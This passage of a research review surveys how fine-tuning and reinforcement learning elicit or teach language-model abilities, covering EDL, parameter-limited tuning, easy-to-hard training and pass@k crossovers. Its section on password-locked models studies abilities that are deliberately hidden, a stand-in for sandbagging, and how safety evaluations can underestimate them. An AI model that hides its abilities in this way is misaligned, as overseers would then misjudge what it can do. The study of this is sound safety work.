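Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows when training brings out an existing ability, because each further example adds less information than the last. When training teaches a new ability, they expect that EDL per example can rise at first, because the examples become useful only in combination. For example, if a task needs 100 separate facts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all.

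The first paper is mostly theory. Its companion, *Bits That Count*, reports experiments on several families of models. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and in many cases a single example recovered a large share of a model's best performance. This can happen when the example only has to show which of the model's abilities to use. For instance, "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one sample answer shows which kind is wanted.

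According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. Such a small number of parameters can't hold much new knowledge, so most of the ability was probably already in the model.

### Whether "elicited" and "taught" are separate categories

These measures identify clear cases of teaching and of elicitation, but training can also fall between the two. In one experiment, Donoway and colleagues taught models a related form of multiplication before training them on the target task. This cut the information that the target task required by a factor of 10 to 100 and made learning it look like elicitation. Whether training teaches a task or elicits it therefore depends on what the model has already learned. With a little less preparation, a model would presumably fall somewhere in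 the middle. *Bits That Count* refers to the predominant mechanism, which allows for both to occur at once.

On the star graphs, a single training run both amplified an existing skill and created a new one. The base model could sometimes solve graphs with five branches of five nodes, so rewarding those successes looks like elicitation. Prakash and Buvanesh report that a model trained only on these smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones, on which the base model had earned no reward. By the sampling test, solving the large graphs was a new ability.

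Different tests can also give different results for the same ability. Gemma-2B could write a program without a docstring, so it passed the sampling test, but standard fine-tuning on 2,000 clean examples did not make it do so. A model that can produce an answer may still need a lot of training to produce it reliably, and how much training it needs matters more for how quickly an overhang can close.

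EDL can mislead in the opposite direction, by making new knowledge look old. Suppose a model learns a new rule that saves 1 bit per answer but applies to only 1% of questions. The average saving is just 0.01 bits per question, so the EDL may be small even though the model knew nothing of the rule before. Output formats can also distort EDL, because a model often learns the required format within a few examples and the substance of the task much later. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. EDL also changes with the learning rate and other training choices, and so far it covers only training on given answers, not reinforcement learning.

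A graded comparison avoids some of these problems. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training a small random fraction of a model's parameters, usually for 100 steps, and dividing the resulting score by the score from training all of them. A ratio near 1 means that training the fraction worked almost as well as training the whole model. Since some behaviours are easy for any model to learn, the method repeats the test on control models of similar size that are thought to lack the behaviour. If the target model needs far fewer trained parameters than the controls to learn the behaviour, it probably already had some of the ability. A control model that also had the ability, unknown to the researchers, would hide this difference.

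## Fine-tuning experiments: how many examples it takes and how far the gain spreads

Researchers seldom know in advance what a model can do, so it is hard to test the theory that a few examples can bring out an ability the model already has. When fine-tuning fails, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have been poor. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by hiding abilities on purpose.

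### Password-locked models

The researchers fine-tuned a capable model on examples that paired prompts containing a password with strong answers, and prompts without it with answers from a much weaker model. In the programming version, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to write good programs with the password and to imitate Pythia-1B without it. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so the researchers could measure how much of that ability a training method recovers when the password is absent.

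Worked examples in the prompt, simple jailbreaks and guesses at the password recovered very little of the hidden performance, unless a guess was very close to the real password. Fine-tuning worked much better. On tasks with long answers, such as programs and maths solutions, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. One likely reason is that a whole program gives the model more information about what to do than a single-letter answer does, and is harder to memorise.

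Restoration failed, or stopped early, in three situations:

- The demonstrations were poor. When they came from Llama-7B, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below its own score with the password, however many demonstrations it saw.
- The model could not imitate the demonstrations well. On explaining bugs in code, good reference answers left a large gap, while answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate closed nearly all of it.
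- There were no demonstrations, only a score for each attempt, and the model almost never succeeded. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability when the weak answers were sometimes right. It recovered nothing when the model had learned to output random tokens.

The first failure matters for safety testing. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, a method that could have underestimated the newer model's abilities.

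Where fine-tuning restored a locked ability, the gain spread widely. Demonstrations from one area of maths fully restored the others. In a model with both maths and programming locked, demonstrations of one also helped restore the other, even when each had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject that had not been locked did not help much.

An ability hidden in this way is probably easier to recover than one a model has only half learned, because the locked model already has a complete, well-practised way of doing the task that training only has to activate. A half-learned skill may have no complete version. The number of demonstrations needed also depends on how the ability was hidden. In a toy task that involved applying simple functions one after another, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked by later fine-tuning.

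Greenblatt and colleagues suggest a harder test for future work: hiding a behaviour that the base model produces only occasionally. That would be much closer to an overhang. Their tests also reveal little about reliability, because they scored only one answer per problem, generated by always picking the likeliest token. Even with the password, the model failed roughly half the maths problems, so fully restoring its performance would only bring it back to that level.

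Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *The Elicitation Game* with abilities they had hidden more firmly. Fine-tuning again worked best, and it was the only method that recovered the hidden programming abilities. In the wider comparison, putting worked examples in the prompt and writing the beginning of the answer for the model both had some success, but directly changing the model's internal activations did not work.

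### How few parameters are enough

Researchers can also limit how many parameters they train, rather than how many examples they use. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 random parameters can close up to half the gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one, but that closing 95% of it takes thousands to tens of thousands. Even 10,000 parameters is only about one in 700,000 of those in a 7-billion-parameter model.

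The 95% is a share of the gap, not a success rate. If a base model scores 40% and full fine-tuning raises it to 80%, closing 95% of the gap gives a score of 78%, so the model still fails 22% of the questions.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes an even smaller intervention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 76% of a set of grade-school maths problems before training. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters raised this to 83%, and using 120 parameters added only one more point. Reinforcement learning reached 91% with 13 parameters and 95% with 120. Since reinforcement learning gained much more with the same number of parameters, something else must have limited supervised fine-tuning, possibly that its examples were not the model's own outputs.

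The gain also depends on the size of the base model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 samples of step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek R1 greatly improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse. They did become better at predicting R1's text, so they had apparently learned how R1 writes without learning to solve more problems. The 32-billion model also improved substantially with 0.03% as many trainable parameters, so its gain did not come simply from having more weights to train.

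The success of a 7-billion-parameter model in the 13-parameter experiment does not necessarily conflict with this, because that model could already solve three-quarters of the problems and most of its gain came from reinforcement learning.

Researchers have even improved Qwen2.5 models by changing their weights at random. They made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each model and tested them. Enough copies beat the original that random guessing worked as a training method, and combining several of the best copies worked better still. This is hard to explain unless much of the ability was already in the original models. However, a change that helped with one task tended to hurt performance on others.

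### How many examples a task needs

Most developers train a model on a real task, where nobody knows how much latent ability the model has. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks from areas such as law, medicine, finance and sport, using 50 to 5,000 examples per task. Accuracy rose with as few as 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it barely moved until the number of examples passed some threshold, then rose sharply. On most tasks it levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples.

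A model's accuracy on a task before training poorly predicted how many examples it would need. Tasks with similar starting scores, whether high or low, often needed very different amounts of data. This weakens the idea that a model with a success rate above zero needs only a few examples to become reliable. It doesn't refute that idea, because Je and Raffel measured average accuracy over questions, not how often the model solved the same question on repeated attempts.

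They did find a better predictor. For any example, one can compute the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that example would move the model's weights. If the gradients of different examples point the same way, a single change to the model improves all of them. If they conflict, the model has to learn more things separately. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and find the 10% on which it is least confident.
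2. Label 32 of these and compute the gradient for each.
3. Measure how well each pair of gradients lines up, and take the median.
4. Use results from other tasks to convert that median into a predicted learning curve.

The curve has a simple form. If a task's maximum score is taken as human level (or the model's best score, if that is higher), then

share of the gap closed by n examples = x^((1 − A)/A)

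Here x is log n divided by log 5,000, and A is the average height of the curve, between 0 and 1. A task with an A of 0.8 needs about 270 examples to close 90% of the gap, while a task with an A of 0.5 needs about 2,100. The predicted A was off by 0.086 on average, compared with about 0.13 for predictions based on the model's confidence or the size of its gradients.

The prediction is much more useful for modest targets than for the demanding ones that matter most to people who want reliability. When the target is 70% of human-level performance, a developer who labels all 5,000 examples wastes 3,860 of them on average, and using the prediction cuts this to 219. When the target is 95%, the prediction cuts the waste only from 1,699 to 1,115.

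After 10,000 examples, Llama was still below about 75% of human level on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, and on a set of medical entrance exam questions. Both tests require many separate facts, which a few thousand examples can't supply. Most of the 30 tasks involve choosing from a fixed set of answers, so the results may not apply to longer tasks.

### When the format limits the gain

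The layout of the training examples can matter as much as their number. An older experiment trained GPT-3.5 to choose chess moves, presenting the same chess information in two formats. One put the whole game so far in a single message, in standard chess notation. The other put each move in a separate message, alternating between the user and the model.

Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%, even among prompts that nearly always produced a move in chess notation. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences between wordings of the single-message prompt, and the versions of the model trained on those wordings began to choose the same moves. The versions trained on separate messages still made more illegal moves. A sister model built to continue text rather than chat outperformed all the fine-tuned versions without any such training, making illegal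 moves at most 0.25% of the time.

Someone who had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on separate messages would therefore have underestimated its chess ability. The experiment's author concluded more broadly that evaluators can learn very little from fine-tuning a model in one format about what it could do in another.

Critics thought this went too far. The training may have used too few examples, or OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have adjusted too few of the model's weights. GPT-3.5 had also probably seen a huge number of games in standard notation, which would make chess an unusual case. And fine-tuning can go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as an unlucky random seed. These are good objections to a general rule about formats, and further reasons not to treat one fine-tuning run as an upper limit on a model's ability.

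The same author later tested how the format affects how far a gain spreads, by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini to judge whether tweets were positive or negative. The training used 256 tweets and a prompt that did not explain the task. Some versions learned natural labels, such as "Positive" and "Negative" or 1 and 0. Others learned a reversed code, with 0 for positive, or the arbitrary labels "Horizontal" and "Vertical". All of them learned the task and could also do it in French. When prompted to give the opposite of the usual evaluation, only versions with natural labels ever did so.

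Format can matter for new skills as well as old ones. In another experiment, gpt-oss-120b learned several tasks, each with answers in either bold or plain text, and was then asked to answer in the other style. It did almost as well in the unpractised style on recent news questions and a simple table puzzle, but much worse on chess puzzles, even though bold text should not affect chess performance. The same happened when the two styles were confident and hesitant answers, and the chess score in the unpractised style began to fall late in training. The size of the effect is uncertain because the model often ignored the request to change style.

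### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers often have plenty of easy examples but few hard ones, because hard examples need experts to write and check them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tested whether easy examples are enough, using models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and general trivia. The experiments used light fine-tuning, examples in the prompt, and simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity.

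The study measured success as a share of the benefit of training on hard questions:

share recovered = (score after easy training − score without labelled examples) / (score after hard training − score without labelled examples)

Training on easy examples usually recovered 70–100% of the improvement on hard questions that came from training on hard examples. For instance, if a model scored 50% on hard questions without labelled examples, 70% after training on hard ones and 66% after training on easy ones, the easy examples would have recovered 80% of the improvement. In a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, Hase (2024) says that high-school questions prepared models for a college science test as well as college questions did, and that third-grade questions worked almost as well.

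Third-grade questions can't teach college physics, so the training must mainly have shown the models how to use knowledge they already had. This is good evidence of elicitation, but weaker evidence that training can make models reliable. The measure compares two kinds of training, and a model can recover all of the benefit while still getting many hard questions wrong. The researchers also could not rule out that some models had seen the test questions and answers during pretraining.

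With a fixed budget, a developer may get better results on hard questions by training only on easy ones. Experts disagree or make mistakes on hard questions, and Hase notes that hard data can cost twice as much to collect and contain twice as many errors.

Training on easy questions may begin to help less when they are very different from the hard ones. A commenter on *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, likewise warns that training on easy data does not work very well if the hard data is different enough, but gives no figures. Prakash and Buvanesh's star-graph puzzles are a clearer example, because training on graphs that were too simple taught the model a shortcut that was useless on larger ones. Easy examples seem to work well when the model needs to be shown which ability to use, and less well when it has to learn a procedure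 that the easy cases don't require.

### Examples built from a model's weaknesses

Developers can also look for a model's particular weaknesses and write examples to fix them. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this for finance and law, starting with 1,161 professional questions and about 20,000 criteria for grading the answers. For example, a criterion might require an answer to identify the right cash-flow figure before computing a ratio.

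A language model described the skill that each criterion tests, and the researchers grouped similar skills into a tree, from broad areas down to narrow ones. They used every criterion to grade the model they wanted to improve, then picked the branches where it failed most often. For each weak branch, they generated 40 new questions, and a stronger "teacher" model wrote the answers. They fine-tuned the weaker model on the roughly 1,000 examples left after filtering.

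Two other ways of choosing 1,000 examples served as comparisons. One picked questions at random from the same field, and the other, EvalTree, found weaknesses by grouping whole questions rather than the criteria used to grade them. The tests were 13 benchmarks in other formats, such as multiple choice. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Field | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
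| Qwen3-4B | Finance | 37.6% | 40.8% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Finance | 44.1% | 43.5% | 45.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Finance | 38.4% | 38.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finance | 36.6% | 36.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Law | 49.9% | 51.7% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Law | 61.2% | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Law | 51.4% | 50.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Law | 46.9% | 48.2% | 51.0% |

Targeted examples beat random ones by an average of about three points. Most of that gain came from Qwen3-4B and Llama. The smaller differences may be noise. In a separate comparison, CRAFT's score for Qwen3-4B on law was 50.4% instead of 53.0%.

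The averages also hide losses on some tasks. With CRAFT's examples, Qwen3-8B scored ten points higher at judging the sentiment of financial text than with random examples. But it scored only 12.7% on questions about company filings, compared with 21.8% with random examples, and it also did worse on questions that combine tables and text.

The main comparison does not include the models before fine-tuning, so Gupta and colleagues show that some examples work better than others, but not how much the models improved, or whether they improved at all. None of the scores is close to what most people would call reliable. Targeted data in this form looks like a way to make steady improvements, but a thousand examples did not close the gap.

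### Rules the examples leave out

A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at one part of a task. Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, trained agents to manage purchases in a simulation where circumstances change. For instance, if a supplier loses its certification, the agent should withdraw the orders that depended on that certification but keep any that have another valid basis.

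Abouzahra fine-tuned four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on over 12,000 steps each. One copy learned from an original set of scenarios, and the other three from an enriched set that added cases with alternative support and cases with delegated authority, where some permissions end when a manager's authority does and others don't. Every prompt contained the full policy. On new kinds of scenario, the fine-tuned agents made the correct decision 77–92% of the time, compared with 54–63% for three models without this training.

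Results on individual rules were much less even. The table gives the number of correct decisions on one set of new scenarios.

| Rule | Before fine-tuning | Original set | Enriched set (three agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an action that has alternative support | 34 of 34 | 8 of 34 | 33–34 of 34 |
| Withdraw an action when its authority ends | 0 of 55 | 13 of 55 | 26–41 of 55 |
| Keep an action whose authority is independent | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 6–9 of 18 |
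| Limit the last action in a forbidden combination | 5 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0–3 of 19 |

The untrained model's perfect score on the first rule is misleading because the model hardly ever withdrew anything. After training on the original set, the agent learned to withdraw an action when something it relied on failed, but it ignored the alternatives. The enriched set included cases with alternatives, and the agents trained on it got almost all of them right.

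Neither set contained forbidden combinations, and the agents seem to have lost the ability to apply the rule against them. In a second set of scenarios, the model applied the rule 15 times out of 21 before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the four agents applied it between zero and six times each. The instructions still stated the rule, but the agents had learned to act as they had in training.

Covering a rule in the training examples is not always enough, either. The agents were supposed to report illegitimate events, such as forged instructions. About a quarter of the training steps included a report, yet all four agents missed every event they should have reported. Abouzahra could not find the cause and has not ruled out a software fault. The enriched examples also covered both kinds of delegated authority, but the agents mostly became more willing to withdraw, which helped with one kind but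 hurt with the other.

Abouzahra trained each agent only once, and the enriched set differed from the original in several ways at once. The untrained models were also more compressed, which may have affected their scores. Even so, the difference between 8 and 33 correct decisions out of 34 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The results for these agents seem to contradict those for the password-locked models, in which a few demonstrations of one subject restored ability in others. The likely explanation is that a single mechanism suppressed all the locked abilities, so a model that starts giving its best answers in algebra may do the same in geometry. A rule about forged instructions has no such connection to one about alternative support, so each rule needs its own examples. Many half-learned skills in real work probably combine a general method the model already has with special cases it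 hasn't learned.

### Damage to other abilities

Fine-tuning on another model's answers can also harm reasoning on tasks unrelated to the examples. Experiments in 2026 trained "student" models on other models' answers to ordinary chat requests. The students kept most of their ability to follow instructions and answer multiple-choice questions, but some did far worse on competition maths, with the greatest losses on the hardest problems.

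Copying a weak teacher explains only part of the decline in maths. Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are much stronger models. The researchers think this happened because the training pushed Qwen to imitate another model's unfamiliar style of reasoning instead of using the layout and habits it had already learned. The students lost much less when they trained on lists of numbers from a weak teacher, which have no reasoning style to copy.

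The damaged student models still had most of the maths ability they seemed to have lost. Training them briefly on chat answers that the same models had written before the damage usually restored most of their maths scores, although the answers had nothing to do with the maths tests. Allowing up to 64 attempts per problem also narrowed the gap between a damaged Qwen model and the original, but did not close it. Fine-tuning had in effect created an overhang by making a model less reliable at something it could still do.

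Some of the damage was harder to undo. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters recovered only partly after training that changed all of its weights. Reinforcement learning restored only some of the student models.

Training a model on its own answers did little or no harm. This was true even when the researchers had told the model to write the answers like a pirate, except that its score on following instructions fell. The model's own correct answers are therefore the safest demonstrations for making a rare success reliable, but collecting them takes many attempts when the model seldom succeeds.

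## Reinforcement learning experiments: more frequent successes or new abilities

In theory, RLVR multiplies the odds of a right answer, so it can make a rare success common but can't produce one that had no chance of occurring before. If real training works the same way, sampling a model many times shows roughly what RLVR could train it to do reliably. If training also adds new abilities, sampling underestimates what the model could learn to do.

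### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a long argument about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives models new abilities or only makes them succeed more often. They compared models' pass@k on the same problems before and after RLVR. A model with new abilities should stay ahead of its base model however many attempts each gets.

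| Task | Models before RLVR | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Six, from grade-school problems to competitions |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Maths with pictures | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The maths models went straight from pretraining to RLVR, while the others had some fine-tuning first. The researchers took k into the hundreds, and up to 1,024 on some tests.

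The trained models solved more problems on single attempts, but the base models caught up once k reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. The point where the two pass@k curves meet is called a crossover. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a maths benchmark, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. A base model eventually overtook even a trained model that had started nearly 30% ahead.

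Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at problems the base model can already solve, but also makes it lose the ability to solve some of them. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero. The researchers also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model, though only on two AIME problems, which is too few to show much. They found the answers similar to ones the base model already tended to give.

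By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat the base model at every k. The small model could therefore learn more, but apparently did not do so through reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

RLVR also left most of the overhang in place. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. This gap varied by less than two points across the algorithms. Lucky guesses may inflate the pass@256 figure.

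### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the chance of such a lucky hit grows with the number of attempts, k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that lucky hits explain the crossovers. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct.

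One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and used a small DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning. When a solution counted only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct, the trained model was ahead at every k (the number of attempts per problem) up to 1,024.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. They checked 25 of the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, all with success rates under 5%, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. On AIME, they found one for five of the six problems they could classify. These samples are small, but one sound solution is enough to show that a model can solve a problem. They also found crossovers in programming, where lucky guesses rarely succeed. Wrong reasoning probably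 inflates pass@k on some maths tests, but it can't explain every crossover. The automatic judge's results are also somewhat uncertain, because a base model's working is often untidy and a judge might mark it down for that.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a verifier that checks only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 20% of its attempts at a problem, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.42, so attempts with correct reasoning score 0.48 above the average and those with faulty reasoning score 0.12 below it. Training therefore favours correct reasoning, as long as it is more likely than faulty reasoning to produce the right answer on that problem. This is a good argument that RLVR rewards more than luck, but it describes how sound reasoning becomes more frequent,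 which is compatible with sharpening.

Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. The main example is ProRL, a small model trained for unusually long on a wide range of tasks. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises the claim as being that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even under extensive sampling. In the one long run that Yue and colleagues describe, however, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They left open whether much more training would reverse this.

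### Testing whether the crossovers are real

Both sides took the crossovers themselves for granted. In September 2026, Yang tested whether they were more than noise.

Researchers usually judge a crossover by plotting two pass@k curves with an error bar at each k. But the estimates for 50 and 51 attempts use the same recorded answers, so a chance error at one k usually appears at neighbouring values too. Yang instead computes the difference between the two models on each problem and draws a band that should contain the whole difference curve with 95% confidence. To set the band's width, Yang gives each problem a random weight, applies it at every k, and repeats this 4,000 times to see how far the curve moves. Yang counts a crossover as supported only if the entire band is above zero at some small k and below zero at some larger one.

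Yang ran nine public RLVR models and their base models on 1,000 maths problems, with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine. All four appeared to show a crossover, at values of k between 25 and 74, but only the one based on Qwen2.5-7B met the standard, by less than a tenth of a point. No other crossover among the nine met it, and this one failed after a correction for the number of tests.

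The other crossovers may still be real. With 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, the test had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss as small as the one Yang estimates for ProRL. Raising that to 80% would take about 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps much more than adding attempts, because a crossover depends on a few problems that happen to be in the test.

### How token limits create or hide a crossover

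Base models tend to ramble more than trained ones, so a tight token limit cuts off more of their answers and lowers their scores more. Yang tested this with DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model trained with RLVR, on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

| Tokens per answer | Base model cut off | DeepScaleR cut off | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible, but not supported |
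| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Supported |

DeepScaleR's lead on single attempts shrank from 19 points at the lowest limit to fewer than eight at the highest. Much of the apparent benefit of training came from the model finishing its answers within the limit.

A token limit can also put the trained model at a disadvantage. On programming problems with an 8,000-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL beat their base model on single attempts, and Yang found no good evidence that the base model overtook them at higher k. A 2,000-token limit cut off 61–82% of their answers but only half of the base model's, and they fell behind it at every k up to 64.

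To remove these distortions, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, checked them for overlap with DeepScaleR's training data and allowed 32,768 tokens per answer. Each model attempted each problem 128 times.

| Trained model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | Change in pass@128 | Solved only before training | Solved only after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 |
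| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | −2.1 points | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | 74% | 80% | +0.8 points | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | −0.1 points | 22 | 21 |

The data support a crossover for both 1.5B models, somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts, but not for either 7B model. AceReason stays ahead throughout. Size may not be the reason for the difference, since the models also differ in training data and methods.

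The last column follows from Yang's other figures and complicates both sides' arguments. All four models solved some problems that their base models had failed 128 times, but failed some that their base models had solved. A pass@k curve shows only the net change. ProRL, the main example of what long training can add, lost three times as many problems as it gained.

### Two problems with the same starting point

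Training can have very different effects on problems that the base model solves equally often. ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. The difference was not due to chance in sampling. When Yang split the 128 attempts at each problem into halves, ProRL solved the first problem 53 and 52 times out of 64 and did not solve the second in either half.

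The two problems had the same success rate before training, but training raised the odds of success about 37-fold on one and cut them to almost nothing on the other. It therefore didn't multiply the odds by the same number on every problem. Yang found similar variation in all 20 sets of results tested, so a model's success rate on a problem before training doesn't determine its success rate afterwards.

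One possible cause is how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose training amplifies the differences between the probabilities of a model's answers by squaring each probability and rescaling them all to add up to one. The right answer starts at 11%. If one wrong answer has the other 89%, the right answer falls to 1.5%. If the 89% is divided equally among 89 wrong answers, the right answer rises to 58%. Rewarding right answers raises both figures, but from very different levels.

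This variation can produce a crossover even when the average success rate rises. Take two problems with a success rate of 1% each, so that pass@128 is 72%. If training raises both to 2%, pass@128 rises to 92%. If it raises one to 4% and lowers the other to zero, the average success rate is again 2%, but pass@128 falls to 50%. When Yang allowed for this variation, success rates on hard problems rose on average. That contradicts the idea that RLVR generally improves performance on easy problems at the expense of hard ones.

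### Problems that lock onto a wrong answer

Yang calls a problem locked if the base model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. In the comparisons with a crossover, visible or supported, about 2–3% of problems were locked. Removing them made every crossover disappear. This result is partly true by definition, because the change in pass@128 is the number of newly solved problems minus the number of locked ones. However, removing the same number of the base model's hardest solved problems did not have this effect.

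Some problems probably count as locked only because every attempt happened to fail. If a model's success rate on a problem stays at one in 128, there is a 37% chance that its next 128 attempts all fail. Yang checked this by running more attempts on 22 problems that had been locked in an earlier test of ProRL, for a total of 4,352 attempts at each. ProRL still never solved 13 of them.

The models' answers are better evidence of a problem. On the locked problems, the trained models nearly always finished with an answer in the right format, but they often repeated the same wrong answer. On the 1,060-problem test, the most common wrong answer to a locked problem made up 51–58% of all attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that were not locked. In half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

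On one problem, for example, the right answer is 179/250, which requires accounting for an overlap between two regions. The ProRL model identified the overlap in its reasoning, but then dropped it and answered 89/125. It gave that answer in 125 of 128 attempts.

Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to continue from. It never reached the right answer when given the first 128 tokens, so a bad first step does not fully explain its failures. It succeeded 2.3% of the time when given 2,048 tokens and 17% when given 4,096, which was nearly the whole solution in these cases.

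DeepScaleR had not trained on the problems in this test, so its locked problems are a side effect of training on other problems. For a user, they are worse than ordinary unreliability, because neither asking again nor taking a vote among several answers will help. They resemble the few prompts that GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always failed on Humanity's First Exam, though it may have failed many of those because it misread pictures.

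### Rewards compared with worked solutions

Public models differ in so many ways that it is hard to say what causes a crossover. Yang therefore trained five copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four were trained with GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, under different settings. The fifth was fine-tuned in the ordinary way on 1,405 problems with worked solutions. Yang tested all five on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each of the hardest 700.

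One of the GRPO models gained 23 points on single attempts, while the fine-tuned model gained 12. But all four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. These losses are small, and the confidence band supports a crossover for only one of the four. The fine-tuned model led the base model clearly at every number of attempts and finished 24 problems ahead.

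Variety in the answers probably explains part of the difference. The base model gave an average of 18 different answers per problem, the fine-tuned model nearly nine and the GRPO models about four. Worked solutions also bring in information from outside the model, as DeepSeek-R1's answers did in the experiment by Yue and colleagues. The GRPO result is still better for closing an overhang, because most users get one answer, and 23 points on the first attempt matter more than a few problems solved only after hundreds of attempts.

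These runs lasted only 100 updates, far fewer than DeepScaleR or ProRL had. Wen and colleagues note that cost has kept most public experiments to models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. It is therefore unclear how often problems lock when leading labs train their much larger models.

### What changes inside a trained model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, looked for new abilities inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They trained one autoencoder on the base model and all the saved versions from RLVR together, so they could follow the same features through training.

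In a small Qwen2.5 model, RLVR substantially changed only about ten features. Those that grew stronger were mostly active on arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps, while those that weakened had more to do with the content of the problem. When Du and colleagues strengthened the first group in the base model without any training, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RLVR. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less, so the short training run had mainly taught the model to put its answers in the required format.

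Longer training did more. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

The researchers then took 29 grade-school maths problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29. This is evidence for sharpening, but the test was easy. The base model was already right on 23.5% of single attempts, and had failed at first only because the software always picked the most likely token. A new ability would be more likely to appear on problems that the base model almost never solves. Even the perfect score on these 29 is compatible with the base model being unable to solve up to about 10% of similar problems.

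### Search agents and previously unsolved questions

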